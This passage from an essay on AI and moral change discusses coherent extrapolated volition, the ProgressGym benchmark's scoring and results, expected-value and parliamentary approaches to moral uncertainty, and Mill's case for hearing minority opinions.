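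The way the AI measures agreement also gives minorities some protection. A firm, consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. The AI would need more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something. Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, it would leave the options open. However, Yudkowsky changed his mind within days about whether the rules on agreement belonged in the AI's starting design.

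He was ambivalent about overriding people's choices. He thought that between human beings, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. He thought different precautions apply to an AI, which might overrule a choice that someone would predictably look back on with horror. He also asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by interracial marriage if they had been shown the America of 2000, and even abolitionists might have wondered whether to continue. This is a difficulty for anyone who says that a system must always wait until people are persuaded.

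The greatest weakness of the proposal is that nobody knows how to carry it out. Statistical estimates of what a better-informed public would think are a crude version of it, and they adjust only for knowledge, not for wisdom or character. People's improved wishes also might not converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* opens by comparing a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. If people's wishes depend so heavily on the society around them, what they would want after learning more may depend on what they learned first and from whom.

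### Learning from nine centuries of text

Qiu and colleagues built *ProgressGym* in 2024 because they feared that existing training methods would lock in unnoticed moral blind spots. They hoped that an AI system could learn from the historical record how moral progress works. The texts in *ProgressGym* date from 1221 to 2022, and a language model trained on each century's texts represents the people of that time. In one challenge, a system sees the values of each century in turn and tries to predict how they will change.

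The scoring treats later values as better. For each century, it finds how closely the system's values match that century or any later one, takes the best match, and adds up the results. With only three centuries, a system with matches of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, in chronological order, would score 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.8. One with matches of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 would score 0.9 three times, or 2.7. Qiu and colleagues therefore assume that any direction morality took was progress, so a nineteenth-century system would earn credit for anticipating the eugenics in twentieth-century books. They nevertheless describe their approach as neutral because they do not assume which way morality moves.

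Even by this standard, extrapolation did not clearly help. With one common training method, the best extrapolating system scored 29.5 at getting ahead of future values, against 23.3 for the best system that only followed the values of each century. With another method, the best following system scored 31.7, the highest score of all, against 31.3 for the best extrapolating system. Either following or a more elaborate form of extrapolation always outscored the simplest form. Qiu and colleagues called these results exploratory and acknowledged that their stand-ins for past people reflected historical trends only to a limited extent.

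The texts were almost entirely in English, and one model represents each century, so the benchmark measures how a society's average views drifted. It cannot test whether a system would have picked the Quakers over the opponents of yeast. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a later paper by the project's lead author, studies the feedback loop itself. It looks for signs of lock-in but leaves ways of reducing it to future research, and it does not try to predict moral change.

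### Weighing several futures

A system could divide its weight among several possible moral futures instead of betting on one minority. Yudkowsky goes some way towards this idea in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he describes combining all the views that humanity might reach after full reflection and acting on what has the most coherent support among them.

Philosophers have developed methods for a closely related problem, how to act when unsure which moral view is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend something like maximizing expected value across the possible views. Suppose a system plans a canteen's menus and thinks there is a 10% chance that eating meat is seriously wrong. If it scores a meat dish as −50 in that case and +2 otherwise, and leaving the dish out as 0, the dish's expected value is 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 2 = −3.2,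 so the system should leave it out. At a 1% chance, the expected value is about +1.5, so the system should keep the dish.

This method gives minority views some influence without requiring anyone to pick a winner, but a view on which the stakes are enormous can dominate the decision. If a sect holds that eating beans is ten thousand times worse than eating meat, even a tiny chance that it is right could remove beans from the menu. Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. Delegates with 5% of the seats could not ban meat, but they could trade their votes on other questions for a good vegetarian dish every day.

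Both methods use the probability that a view is right, whereas a forecast gives the probability that it will win. A system that used the forecast instead would again be following the expected winner, only with smaller bets. Smaller bets do have an advantage, because a mistake then does less harm and is easier to undo.

### Keeping every minority able to argue

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill defended minorities without trying to predict which would succeed. He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, and that people who silence it assume they cannot be wrong. It may be partly true and supply something the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will come to hold the accepted view as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it.

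Mill called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution, and observed that the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Luther and been put down each time. He thought a true opinion's only advantage was that people would keep rediscovering it until it appeared at a time when it could survive. On large open questions, he held that if either side deserved encouragement as well as tolerance, it was the one in the minority at that time and place.

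An AI system following Mill would give a minority's best arguments to anyone who asked about a disputed question, and say how few people accept them. It would not need to know whether the group was growing. This makes the policy harder to exploit, because an argument is no stronger when ten thousand fake accounts repeat it. The policy also works against lock-in, because users would keep seeing views that the majority and the model's training might otherwise crowd out.

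The policy has limits. Nobody has time to hear every minority, so the system must still choose which arguments are worth a user's attention, and it can make a settled question look open by giving a crank equal space. Mill allowed that an opinion loses its protection when someone uses it to incite violence, as when a speaker tells an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, also wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement. Because he was sure how those societies ought to develop, he denied their members the hearing he demanded for dissenters in England.

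Giving the minority a fair hearing also does not settle what the system should do when someone asks for its help. A mother in northern China in 1900 who asked how to bind her daughter's feet would have needed an answer that day. The system could have told her about families who had pledged to stop the practice and arranged marriages among themselves. Whether it should also have refused to explain the binding depends on what binding does to a six-year-old girl, and the system could have known that without predicting that the custom would end within a few decades.
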